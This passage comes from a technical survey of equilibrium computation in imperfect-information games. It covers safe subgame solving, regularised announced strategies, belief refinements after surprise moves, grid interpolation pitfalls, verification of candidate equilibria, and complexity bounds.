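Player 2 has Bob's problem, because every reply to the equilibrium mix is worth 0. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) illustrates the danger with ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a program deletes player 2's strategy to save memory and later recomputes it from the belief that player 1 chose each move with probability 1/3. Always playing rock is then a best reply, but player 1 can switch to paper and win every time.

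The remedy is to store the opponent's *counterfactual values*. The counterfactual value of a situation is the opponent's expected payoff there, multiplied by the probability of reaching it if the opponent does everything possible to get there. In the ordinary game's equilibrium, the values for rock, paper and scissors are all 0. If player 2 always plays rock, they become 0, 1 and $-1$, and the increase for paper shows that player 2 is making a mistake. Apart from the weighting, counterfactual values are the amounts due to each type in the dual game.

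Burch and colleagues recompute the strategy in a modified subgame, where a subgame is the part of the game that follows certain public events. Before it starts, the opponent sees their own situation and may either play on or leave with the stored value. The opponent will play on wherever the new strategy allows more than that, so solving the modified game produces a strategy that never does. Burch and colleagues prove that the new strategy is then no easier to exploit in the whole game than the old one. With doubled scissors and stored values of 0, player 2's probabilities must satisfy

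$$2s-p\le0,\qquad r-2s\le0,\qquad 2p-2r\le0,$$

and the only solution is again 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

However, the strength of the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the stored values. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a game in which player 1 privately sees the result of a fair coin flip and can sell the coin or play on. Selling is worth 0.5 with heads and $-0.5$ with tails. If player 1 plays on, player 2 guesses the side, and player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. Player 2 should guess heads with probability 1/4. Playing on is then worth exactly as much as selling for both types, and player 1 averages 0. If the two sale values were swapped, player 2 should guess heads with probability 3/4, even though the payoffs from guessing would be the same.

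Suppose a program starts from a rough strategy in which player 1 plays on three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. A player who plays on then has heads with probability 0.6, so a program that uses only this belief will always guess heads. Player 1 can respond by selling heads and playing on with tails, which averages 0.75. Against player 2's own rough strategy, playing on gives player 1 0 with heads and 0.5 with tails. Player 1 would therefore sell heads for 0.5 and play on with tails, averaging 0.5 instead of 0.75.

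Storing these two values guarantees that player 2 does no worse than that, but the best result is 0. To reach it, player 2 should let a player with heads get 0.5 instead of 0. This doesn't hurt player 2, because that player could have sold the coin for 0.5 anyway, and it lets player 2 lower the amount for tails from 0.5 to $-0.5$. Brown and Sandholm build such adjustments into their method, taking care that several subgames don't all use the same slack. (The paper gives 3/4 as the probability that player 2 guesses heads here, but this contradicts its earlier solution and would leave player 1 with 0.5.) The method was a key part of Libratus, which in 2017 became the first program to beat top human players at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

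*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) describes continual re-solving, a related approach that repeats the computation throughout the game and uses neural networks to estimate values. The poker program DeepStack uses this approach.

### Announced strategies

Another way to make beliefs and strategies consistent is to have all players announce their prescriptions as they play. Everyone can then compute the correct belief, even after a deviation, and ordinary backward induction applies. This gives optimal strategies for teams. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2023) shows that it may not give optimal strategies for opponents.

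With doubled scissors, player 1 announces the mix 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, and player 2 can reply with anything, including scissors every time. This is an equilibrium of the game with announcements because player 1 has to announce any change and player 2 would react to it. Without announcements, player 1 could secretly switch to rock and win 2 points every time, the most the game allows. Sokota and colleagues prove that equilibria of the announced game can be as exploitable as any strategy in the original game. Later players can "slack off", as they put it, because earlier players can't secretly punish them.

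Sokota and colleagues solve this with *regularisation*, a small change to the payoffs that rewards players for randomising. Each player receives a bonus from the other, equal to $\alpha$ times the entropy of the recipient's own mix, $-\sum_a\gamma(a)\ln\gamma(a)$, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Every subgame then has exactly one equilibrium, so player 2 no longer has a choice among best replies. They prove that, with these payoffs, the equilibrium of the announced game is also the equilibrium of the game without announcements.

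The bonus makes the result slightly exploitable under the original payoffs, by at most $\alpha T\ln m$ in a game with $T$ moves and $m$ options per move. For doubled scissors this is about $2.2\alpha$. In an experiment with this game, the strategies computed without a bonus became unexploitable in the announced game but stayed highly exploitable in the original one. With a fixed bonus, exploitability settled at a low level, and with a bonus that shrank over time, it went to zero.

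Regularisation also gives the coin game a belief-based equilibrium. With the entropy bonus, Bob guesses tails with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{(3q-1)/\alpha}},$$

which falls smoothly as $q$ rises past 1/3. For $\alpha=0.01$, Alice turns tails with probability 0.331 and leaves heads with probability 0.341, instead of 1/3 for both. Bob's belief in heads is then 0.334 after a turn and 0.337 otherwise, and he guesses tails with probability 0.432 and 0.230. The tiny difference between the beliefs now carries the information that Bob previously had to store as amounts due.

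Accuracy matters because an error of 0.003 in the belief is enough to confuse the two cases, and the gap between them shrinks in proportion to $\alpha$. Similarly, Sokota and colleagues note that in methods with an option to leave, a slight change in the stored values can make the computed strategy jump, and a program has to estimate those values separately. For a fixed $\alpha$, the regularised strategy changes continuously with the belief.

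Sokota and colleagues prove their result only for zero-sum games and suggest that a weaker form might hold more generally. The full result can't extend to the warranty game, because a bad seller there gains by announcing a strategy, and a small entropy bonus would barely reduce that gain.

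## Which equilibria does the method find, and which does it miss?

If every stage has a solution, the backward and forward passes produce an equilibrium. Vasal and colleagues also prove that any perfect Bayesian equilibrium meeting two conditions can be generated from some table that solves the stage equation. The conditions are that actions depend only on the public belief and the player's current type, and that beliefs follow the algorithm's update rule, including its rule for unexpected actions.

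The proof is by contradiction. Such an equilibrium gives a table with a prescription for each belief that a public history can lead to. Suppose one of these prescriptions did not solve the stage equation. Then some type of some player could gain by choosing a different action once and returning to the table afterwards. The other players would still update with the prescription they expected, as the stage equation assumes, so the player would also gain in the actual game, which is impossible in an equilibrium.

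The theorem covers only beliefs that some history can reach, on or off the equilibrium path. The other entries can be anything, so a gap in the table is sometimes harmless. The coin game with a bonus of 0.1 has no belief-based equilibrium if the prior probability of heads is between 1/3 and 2/3, but it has one at a prior of 0.2, in which Alice always leaves the coin and Bob guesses tails. If she unexpectedly turned it, Bob's belief in heads would be 0.8 and he would guess heads. Leaving the coin therefore earns her 0.1 rather than 0 when tails is showing, and 2.1 rather than 1 when heads is showing. A backward pass that requires an entry for every prior would stop at the gap, although this equilibrium never uses the missing entries.

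One run of the algorithm finds only one equilibrium for each prior. When a stage has several solutions, as in the public-goods game, finding the other equilibria requires repeating the backward pass with different solutions chosen. The theorem takes the rule for unexpected actions as given, so it doesn't cover equilibria that need a different rule, such as Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium in the entry game.

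### A penalty that costs nothing

Tang and colleagues give a small example of an equilibrium outside the class. Alice can take 1 from Bob or leave it. Bob sees her move and gives her either a reward of 1 or a penalty of 1, neither of which changes his own payoff. Neither player has a private type, so there are no beliefs about types, and Alice's move has no effect on the payoffs that follow.

In one equilibrium, Bob rewards Alice whether or not she takes the money. She takes it and ends up with 2, while Bob ends up with $-1$. In another, he rewards her only if she leaves the money. Leaving it gives her 1 and taking it gives her $1-1=0$, so she leaves it and Bob loses nothing. If Bob's choice can depend only on the belief, he has to treat her the same way whether she takes the money or leaves it. She then always takes it, and he always loses 1.

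Bob's threat is optimal after every history, because he gets the same payoff whether he penalizes or rewards. But it depends on that exact indifference. If penalizing gave him 0.01 less than rewarding, he would never do it. The threat in the A-or-B game, to play B if player 1 takes the extra 0.5, survives small changes in the payoffs because each player strictly prefers to match the other. Making play depend only on beliefs removes both equilibria.

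### Should the past matter?

Vasal and colleagues defend the restriction as economists defend Markov perfect equilibrium, arguing that players may find it easier to settle on simple strategies. Maskin and Tirole's underlying idea is that past events should affect behaviour only if they still affect the players' options or payoffs. If two histories leave the players with the same options and payoffs, they behave differently after them only because they expect each other to.

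In the games Tavafoghi and colleagues study, each player would face a hard decision problem even if nobody else acted strategically. They consider it implausible that these players would also work out a system of mutual punishments and rewards. They describe equilibria based on compressed information as simpler and more robust.

Limited memory provides another foundation. Suppose players move one at a time, nobody remembers moves more than three steps back, and each player has a tiny private preference for one action or another, so exact ties practically never occur. Consider a move made three steps ago that no longer affects payoffs. Everyone who acts after the current player will have forgotten it, so the current player has no reason to react to it either. This means nobody reacts to payoff-irrelevant moves more than two steps back, and repeating the argument rules out reactions to more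 recent ones too. In Bob's case one step of the argument is enough, because he follows his tiny preference whatever Alice did. The argument fails if players move simultaneously, because each may react to an old event simply because the other does, so it doesn't rule out the A-or-B threat.

On the other side, punishments and rewards are what much of the research on repeated games is about. As Tavafoghi and colleagues note, they can give players more than they would get by repeating a one-period equilibrium. The public-goods game without a last period shows how much can be lost. Suppose both players are known to have the high cost of 1.2, so each loses 0.2 by contributing and gains 1 when only the other contributes. They could take turns and stop forever if anyone skips a turn. A player whose turn it is then compares 0 with

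$$-0.2+\delta-0.2\,\delta^2+\delta^3-\dots=\frac{\delta-0.2}{1-\delta^2},$$

which is positive for any discount factor $\delta$ above 0.2.

Belief-based strategies cannot sustain this cooperation. Both costs are already known, so skipping a turn doesn't change the belief and therefore doesn't affect later play. Neither player contributes, and both get 0. Vasal and colleagues report values between 0.3 and 0.395 for high-cost players over all beliefs at $\delta=0.95$, but their equation gives 0 at this belief.

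Belief-based play allows a player to acquire a reputation for having a certain type, and the weak monopolist in the entry game has such a reputation to protect. The restriction excludes a reputation for past conduct among players who have nothing left to learn about each other. So if the method finds no cooperation in a game, that is poor evidence that real players couldn't cooperate. Vasal and colleagues do not claim that belief-based outcomes are better or worse than others.

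### What to believe after a surprise

The rule for unexpected actions is an input to the method, and different rules produce different equilibria. For example, suppose the buyer from the warranty game buys if the probability that the product is good is at least 2/3, and that probability starts at 1/2. Instead of offering a warranty, the seller can buy a certificate, which costs a good seller 0.5 and a bad seller 0.8. Either type of seller earns 1 from a sale.

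In one equilibrium, nobody buys a certificate. The buyer refuses uncertified products, and both types of seller earn 0. This equilibrium depends on what the buyer would conclude from a certificate.

If the belief stays at 1/2, the buyer also refuses certified products, so buying a certificate would waste money and the equilibrium holds.

The *intuitive criterion*, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed for signalling games, excludes any type that could not gain from the surprising action, no matter how others responded. A bad seller with a certificate earns $1-0.8=0.2$ if the buyer buys, so the criterion excludes neither type and does not rule out the equilibrium. If the certificate cost a bad seller 1.5, that seller would earn $-0.5$ even if the buyer bought. The buyer would then have to conclude that a product with a certificate is good and buy it, so a good seller would get a certificate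 and the equilibrium would no longer hold.

Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel's *divinity* also compares how willing each type is to deviate. A good seller gains from a certificate if the buyer then buys with probability above 0.5, and a bad seller only if that probability is above 0.8. Since the good seller is more willing to deviate, a certificate must not lower the belief that the product is good. A belief of 1/2 is still allowed, so the equilibrium survives. A stricter version, *universal divinity*, attributes the certificate entirely to the type that is more willing to deviate. The belief is then 1, the buyer buys, and the equilibrium fails.

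| Rule | Belief after a certificate, bad seller's cost 0.8 | Can nobody buying one be an equilibrium? | Belief if the cost is 1.5 | Can nobody buying one be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1/2 | Yes | 1/2 | Yes |
| Intuitive criterion | Anything | Yes | 1 | No |
| Divinity | 1/2 or more | Yes | 1 | No |
| Universal divinity | 1 | No | 1 | No |

When the bad seller's cost is 0.8, there is another equilibrium, which satisfies all four rules. Good sellers always get certificates and bad sellers get them half the time. The buyer's belief after a certificate is 2/3, and the buyer accepts with probability 0.8, so a good seller earns 0.3. The table entry for a prior of 1/2 can therefore give good sellers either 0 or 0.3 under the unchanged rule, but only 0.3 under universal divinity. This difference carries over to the calculations for any earlier period.

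Universal divinity can also keep an equilibrium that the unchanged rule eliminates. Suppose the prior is 0.8, the bad seller's cost is again 0.8, and both types buy certificates. Under the unchanged rule, the belief stays at 0.8 when a seller unexpectedly has no certificate, so the buyer still buys. Neither type would then pay for a certificate, which eliminates this wasteful equilibrium. Under universal divinity, the equilibrium survives. The bad seller gains from skipping the certificate if the buyer accepts uncertified products with probability above 0.2, while the good seller needs a probability above 0.5. The buyer therefore infers that a seller without a certificate is bad and refuses to buy.

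Cho (1987), in *A Refinement of Sequential Equilibrium*, extends the intuitive criterion from signalling games to extensive-form games in general. Using it in the recursion takes extra work, because the belief after a surprise now depends on payoffs. With one informed player, the criterion excludes type $x$ after an unexpected action $a$ if

$$\max_q\big\{R(x,a)+V_{t+1}(q,x)\big\}<V_t(\pi,x),$$

where $q$ runs over all the beliefs that others might adopt. The right-hand side is the value that the current stage is supposed to determine, so the update rule has become part of the stage's fixed-point problem. Cho shows that equilibria satisfying the extended criterion exist in almost all games, but they need not be belief-based.

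### Beliefs that have reached certainty

If types never change, Bayes' rule can't raise a type's probability from zero. The rule that leaves beliefs unchanged after a surprise also keeps it at zero, so once others are certain of a player's type, they stay certain whatever the player does.

A version of Spence's education model shows why that matters. A worker is equally likely to be able, and produce 1, or less able, and produce 0. School lasts up to two days, and each day costs an able worker 0.3 and a less able worker 0.6. When the worker leaves school, competing firms pay what they expect the worker to produce.

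In the standard equilibrium, able workers attend both days and less able workers stay away. An able worker earns $1-0.6=0.4$. A less able worker who attended both days would end up with $1-1.2=-0.2$, so imitating an able worker isn't worthwhile. Firms pay nothing to anyone who leaves after one day.

But after the first day, only able workers are still in school, so the firms are already certain that a remaining worker is able. To pay nothing to a worker who then leaves, they must become certain that the worker is less able. Sequential equilibrium allows this switch, but the unchanged rule doesn't. Under that rule, a worker who leaves after one day gets 1, so able workers would leave then and keep 0.7. Less able workers would copy them and keep 0.4, so the two types would no longer separate. The algorithm could instead find an equilibrium in which all able workers and two thirds of the less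 able attend for one day. The wage is then 0.6, able workers keep 0.3, and the less able are indifferent between attending and not attending.

Madrigal, Tan and Werlang (1987), in *Support restrictions and sequential equilibria*, study the general requirement that beliefs never restore a type they have ruled out. They use an example to explain why equilibria satisfying it often do not exist, and find that it can exclude "very salient equilibria". The two-day equilibrium seems to be one of these.

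Dropping the requirement brings back such equilibria, but may leave too many of them. Noldeke and van Damme (1990), in *Signalling in a Dynamic Labour Market*, analyse a version of Spence's model in which workers can't commit to an amount of education and firms can make offers at any time. They find many sequential equilibria, some of which sustain implicit collusion even though the game is finite.

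If types change over time, certainty about them doesn't last. For example, a power supplier's cost might be known to be low today and have a 0.8 probability of staying the same. Tomorrow's cost is then low with probability 0.8, so the supplier's next bid can again be informative. Beliefs get stuck at certainty only when types are fixed or when some changes of type are impossible.

### What can a surprise reveal?

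Some conclusions seem unreasonable after any surprise. Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, complains that applied papers often say they use Bayes' rule "where applicable" without defining where that is. In Watson's example, nature picks one of two states with equal probability. Player 1 doesn't see the state but chooses a test of it. Player 2 sees the chosen test and its result, then acts. Player 2's payoffs are those of the buyer in the warranty game, so we can think of the state as a product's quality and player 1 as a seller who doesn't know it.

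The seller's best test passes every good product and half of the bad ones. After a pass, the buyer believes the product is good with probability 2/3 and buys it, so the seller makes a sale with probability 0.75. But weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which doesn't restrict beliefs after unexpected moves, also allows the seller to choose a perfectly accurate test and sell with probability 0.5. The buyer deters the seller from switching to the better test by treating a pass on it as proof that the product is bad, even though the seller doesn't know the product's quality and so can't reveal it by choosing a test.

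Watson rules this out with *plain consistency*. The buyer initially regards the seller's choice of test and the product's quality as independent, then learns which test the seller chose and that the product's quality is one that passes it. The choice had probability zero, so the buyer can't apply Bayes' rule to both facts together, but plain consistency requires the buyer to apply it to quality alone. The buyer's belief after a pass is then 2/3, and the seller chooses the better test in every equilibrium that satisfies the condition.

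Watson proves that a moderate version of the condition implies subgame perfection, which means that play is an equilibrium in every subgame. In games with independent types and public actions, it also supports the principle that only a player's own actions should change what others believe about that player's type. Vasal and colleagues' update satisfies this principle automatically because it has a separate factor for each player. But plain consistency doesn't determine which rule to use for certificates, because the seller knows the quality and the surprising action is the seller's own.

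The condition applies separately to each player and each step from one of that player's information sets to the next. Two players may therefore draw different conclusions from the same surprise, and a player's conclusion may depend on their own type. The number-picking game of Tang and colleagues uses this freedom, because player 2's threat requires player 2 to hold different beliefs after heads and after tails of a private coin flip. With the threat, player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 1. If player 2's strategy ignores the coin, player 1 takes the 0.2 in every weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, and player 2 gets at most 0.

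Tang and colleagues point out that the beliefs behind this threat also satisfy plain consistency. They violate the stricter definition of Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, under which players can't signal what they don't know. Sequential equilibrium also rules them out, so forgetting the coin loses no sequential equilibrium payoffs. Pierpaolo Battigalli's definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium coincides with sequential equilibrium when there are two players, so it avoids the loss too. Tang and colleagues conjecture that it also avoids the loss with three or more players, but they expect this to be difficult to prove because Battigalli's conditions are complex.

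## How are these recursions computed, and at what cost?

With a rule for unexpected actions in place, the backward pass is a matter of computation. How much it saves over a search through histories depends on the length of the game. With two players and two actions each, the 262,144 public histories before the last move of a ten-period game become about 275 billion in a twenty-period game. If each player has two types, the public belief is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 has $101^2=10{,}201$ such pairs in every period, however long the game lasts. (In the first seven periods there are fewer histories than grid points.)

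The grid grows quickly, however, with the number of types or players.

| Players | Types per player | Beliefs on a grid with spacing 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10,201 |
| 3 | 2 | 1,030,301 |
| 2 | 3 | 26,532,801 |
| 2 | 5 | about $2.1\times10^{13}$ |

With five types, a belief about one player consists of four free probabilities, so two players need up to $101^8$ points, or about $10^{16}$. Even though the table omits combinations that add up to more than 1, a computer that solved a million stage equations per second would need about eight months for a single period. Normally distributed types avoid this growth because a mean and a variance describe the whole belief.

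### Between the grid points

Bayes' rule rarely produces a belief that lies exactly on the grid, so a program must estimate values between grid points. Linear interpolation works well where the value function is smooth, but not where it jumps. In the coin game, if the coin shows heads after her move, Alice expects 2 when Bob's belief in heads is 0.33 and 0 when it is 0.34, because he switches guesses at 1/3. Interpolation gives 1 at a belief of 0.335, where the correct value is 0. With a grid ten times finer, the same error occurs at 0.3335. A finer grid shrinks the region where values are wrong, but not the size of the error. Equilibrium beliefs often lie exactly at a jump, because a player is willing to randomise there.

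Interpolation can make a program report an equilibrium that doesn't exist. With a bonus of 0.1, the coin game has no belief-based equilibrium. But suppose the program also interpolates Bob's play, so that his probability of guessing tails falls in a straight line from 1 at a belief of 0.33 to 0 at 0.34. He then guesses tails with the two probabilities he needs, 0.433 and 0.233, at beliefs of 0.3357 and 0.3377. Alice can produce both beliefs by turning tails with probability 0.334 and leaving heads with probability 0.340, so the program reports a solution. In the actual game this is only an approximate equilibrium, since Bob would gain about 0.003 by always guessing heads.

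That may be accurate enough if Bob follows the interpolated strategy. But if the program keeps only the values and computes his best guess during play, he will guess heads after either move, because both beliefs are above 1/3. Alice can then make the coin show tails every time and average 1.05 instead of 0.717.

### Solving one entry

One way to solve a stage equation is to go through cases, as Vasal and colleagues suggest for the public-goods game. There are 81 cases because each of the four probabilities can be 0, 1 or something in between. Each probability in between adds both an unknown and an equation, since a type that randomises must be indifferent between its actions.

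The number of cases is 3 raised to the total number of types, so there are 59,049 cases at every belief when two players have five types each. With three actions instead of two, each type can use any of seven combinations of actions rather than three, which gives $7^4=2{,}401$ cases for two players with two types each.

Knowing in advance whether a solution exists would help. For two players with two fixed types and two actions each, Vasal and colleagues prove that one exists under a condition on the points where a type's gain from choosing one action over the other jumps. At each such point, the gain must either be zero or have the same sign as at all nearby points. This condition is not necessary, since the first period of their public-goods game fails it but has several solutions.

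The alternative is to guess the prescriptions, compute each type's best reply, and repeat with those replies as the new guess. This needs no list of cases, but it can cycle forever, as it does in the warranty game. Moving the guess only part of the way towards the best replies often helps, but doesn't guarantee convergence.

### Checking a candidate

Checking candidate strategies is easier than finding them, whatever method is used to find them. If the belief updates are held fixed at those the strategies imply, the Bellman equation gives each player's best achievable payoff. The error, usually written $\varepsilon$, is the largest amount by which any type of any player could improve their payoff at any belief. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the strategies are an equilibrium.

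Suppose a program reports that low-cost players in the two-period public-goods game contribute in the first period with probability 0.8, instead of the correct 0.741. The other player then contributes with probability $0.9\times0.8=0.72$, and the belief that a player who doesn't contribute has a high cost is 0.357. A low-cost player gets 1.6 by contributing and

$$0.72\times2+0.28\times0.8=1.664$$

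by not contributing. The candidate strategy averages 1.613, so the error is about 0.051. If the program let the belief follow the deviation, never contributing would appear to be worth only 1.52.

The check has to use exact updates and payoffs, because interpolated ones would hide errors like Bob's 0.003. It would also have caught a discrepancy in the results of Vasal and colleagues, who report a value of at least 0.3 for the infinite-horizon public-goods game when both players are known to have high costs, although their equation gives 0.

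### Sequential auctions

Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken (2023), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification*, combine the backward pass with such a check. Their auctions sell several items over several rounds, and both values and bids can be any number in a range. They divide the range of values into intervals, typically 100, and have all bidders whose values fall in the same interval bid the same amount. Each announced result then rules out some intervals, so only finitely many beliefs can arise. If an announcement could not occur under the strategies, the program assigns it one of these beliefs, which perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows.

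The number of beliefs can still be enormous, because the remaining intervals might form almost any subset of the 100 intervals. Thoma and colleagues therefore require bidders with higher values to bid more. If the winning bid is public, everyone then knows only that the losers' values lie below some cutoff, and there are about 100 possible cutoffs.

Two results make the check feasible. First, a bidder who changes strategy for the whole auction gains at most the sum, over the rounds, of the largest gain from changing a single bid in that round. If no single change gains more than 0.001 in any of four rounds, no strategy gains more than 0.004. Second, the largest gain within an interval of values occurs at one of its ends, so finitely many comparisons cover every value. This holds because the payoff from a fixed bid is linear in the bidder's value and the best achievable payoff is convex.

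In experiments on twelve auctions with known equilibria, the computed bidding strategies differed from the correct ones by an average of 0.003 to 0.014 per auction, with values or costs spread over a range of length 1. The computations took 3 to 176 core hours. For first-price auctions, the time rose from 22 core hours with three bidders and two items to 176 with five bidders and four items, though a program can work on different beliefs in parallel.

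Thoma and colleagues also solved an auction that had no known solution. Two local bidders each want one of two items, and a global bidder wants both. If the pair is worth less than 1.1 to the global bidder, it bids cautiously for the first item, because it may win that item and then lose the second. In the check, the estimated error was 0.000147, with values of up to 1 for the local bidders and 2 for the global one. The error bound is proven, but this figure is an estimate because the program searches numerically for the best bids using random samples.

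### Searching the whole tree

If a game fits in a computer's memory, one can also work directly on the game tree, without a table of beliefs. *Counterfactual regret minimisation*, a standard method for poker, plays the game against itself many times. At each information set it records each action's regret, which is how much better that action would have done so far, and favours the actions with the largest regret. At the end it averages the strategies it has used. It gives little weight to positions that the players rarely reach, so its strategy there can be poor.

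In *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) change the method so that it minimises regret at every information set as if play had reached it. After each round of play, the algorithm recomputes beliefs using Bayes' rule where possible, and elsewhere spreads them evenly over the most plausible positions. They prove that the running time is at most proportional to the product of the number of rounds, the size of the tree and the square of the largest number of actions.

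They also give a proof that the algorithm converges to a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The proof has to link the regret accumulated while beliefs change to the regret of the final average strategy under its own belief, and in general the two can differ. Suppose a bad seller in the warranty game alternates between offering a warranty with probability 0.2 and with probability 1, and the buyer always buys. The buyer's beliefs, 0.833 and 0.5, average 2/3, so the buyer has no regret on average. But the seller's average probability is 0.6, which implies a belief of 0.625, and at that belief buying loses 0.125. Checking the output therefore seems wise even in zero-sum games, and Konicki and colleagues supply procedures for doing so.

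For games that are not zero-sum, the evidence is experimental. Konicki and colleagues ran the algorithm on about 2,000 games derived from a variant of the card game Goofspiel, with payoffs of around 10. After 500 rounds, the largest gain from changing one action at any information set averaged 0.0104 in the smaller variant and 0.0113 in the larger. After 5,000 rounds, the averages were 0.0073 and 0.0096. These gains are small, but running ten times as many rounds reduced them by only 30 and 15 percent, so they may not go to zero.

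The games came from *empirical game-theoretic analysis*, which studies situations too complicated to write down but possible to simulate. A program builds a small model game from a few strategies, solves it, trains a good reply to the solution in the simulator, adds that reply to the model, and repeats. In the Goofspiel variant, solving the model for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium mostly led to better models than solving it for an ordinary Nash equilibrium, but there were only five trials. In 25 trials of a bargaining game, neither was clearly better. Konicki and colleagues suggest that the bargaining models contained too little hidden information for beliefs to matter.

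### Two teams

In some zero-sum games, beliefs don't need probabilities, so no grid is needed. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, consider two opposing teams whose members agree on a plan beforehand but can't communicate during play. Each team draws a complete plan at random before the game, and its coordinator then issues prescriptions without randomising. The coordinator's belief is just the set of positions still possible given the prescriptions so far and what the whole team knows, and there are finitely many such sets.

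If the converted game keeps a separate branch for each sequence of beliefs and prescriptions, it can have up to $b^{d(2k+1)}$ nodes, where $b$ is the largest number of actions, $d$ is the length of the game, and $k$ measures how much private information the members of a team may hold. Merging all branches that lead to the same belief reduces the bound to $N(b+1)^{k+1}$ connections for each team, where $N$ is the number of nodes in the original game. The length of the game then no longer multiplies $k$ in the exponent. With $b=2$, $d=10$ and $k=6$, the first bound is about $10^{39}$ nodes and the second is at most 4.5 million connections.

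The table shows four of the experiments, in which two players team up against a third in simplified forms of poker. The times are those taken to reach an accuracy of 0.0001. The older method builds a list of complete team plans, adding the best reply at each step.

| Game | Nodes | $k$ | Nodes with separate branches | Team's connections after merging | Time with merging | Time with older method |
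|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 8 ranks | 8,401 | 16 | 618 million | 15.6 million | 98 s | 0.3 s |
| Kuhn poker, 12 ranks | 33,001 | 24 | not computed | not computed | out of memory | 1.4 s |
| Leduc poker, 4 ranks | 40,409 | 8 | 53 million | 417,027 | 2 s | 6 min |
| Leduc poker, 2 ranks, up to 5 bets | 1,299,005 | 4 | 178 million | 4.2 million | 43 s | over 6 h |

The amount of computation depends far more on $k$ than on the size of the original game. In Kuhn poker, each of the two team members may hold any card, so $k$ is twice the number of ranks. For two teams of two playing Texas hold'em, $k$ could be as high as 2,652, which makes the bound useless.

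### What no algorithm can avoid

Some of this computation seems unavoidable in the worst case. Carminati and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption about finding cliques in networks, no algorithm can confine the exponential growth to a factor that depends only on $k$.

*On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) proves that finding an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium is PPAD-complete even when everyone sees the state, so hidden information isn't the only source of difficulty. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but no known method solves all of them in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-period game is already this hard, and the stage equation becomes that problem when each player has one type and no later period remains. The result concerns large games,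 so it doesn't prevent solving a stage with two actions.

Games without a last period are hard to solve even if players take turns and see everything. With a last period, ordinary backward induction would solve such a game quickly. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (2025) proves that, with two players, finding an equilibrium in which play depends only on the current state is in the class PPAD, and that finding an approximate one is as hard as any problem in that class. The exact difficulty with three or more players is still unknown. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) cites an earlier finding that learning methods based only on values fail to find these equilibria in some games. The indifferent entrant in the chain-store game shows why values may not be enough, since its own values don't determine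 how often it should enter.

The worst case is even harder when states are hidden, but *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* proves a better bound under two conditions. Players must share enough of their information, and their observations must be informative enough that different beliefs about the state lead to noticeably different predictions. Old observations then matter little, so the algorithm can replace the exact belief with a short record of recent events. Its running time is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. A similar bound holds for the data needed if players must learn the game's rules by playing.

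The algorithm finds approximate Nash equilibria only if the game is zero-sum or the players share a goal. In other games it finds correlated equilibria, in which a shared random signal coordinates the players. The planning method also requires beliefs that don't depend on strategies, so these bounds don't extend to games in which actions reveal private information.
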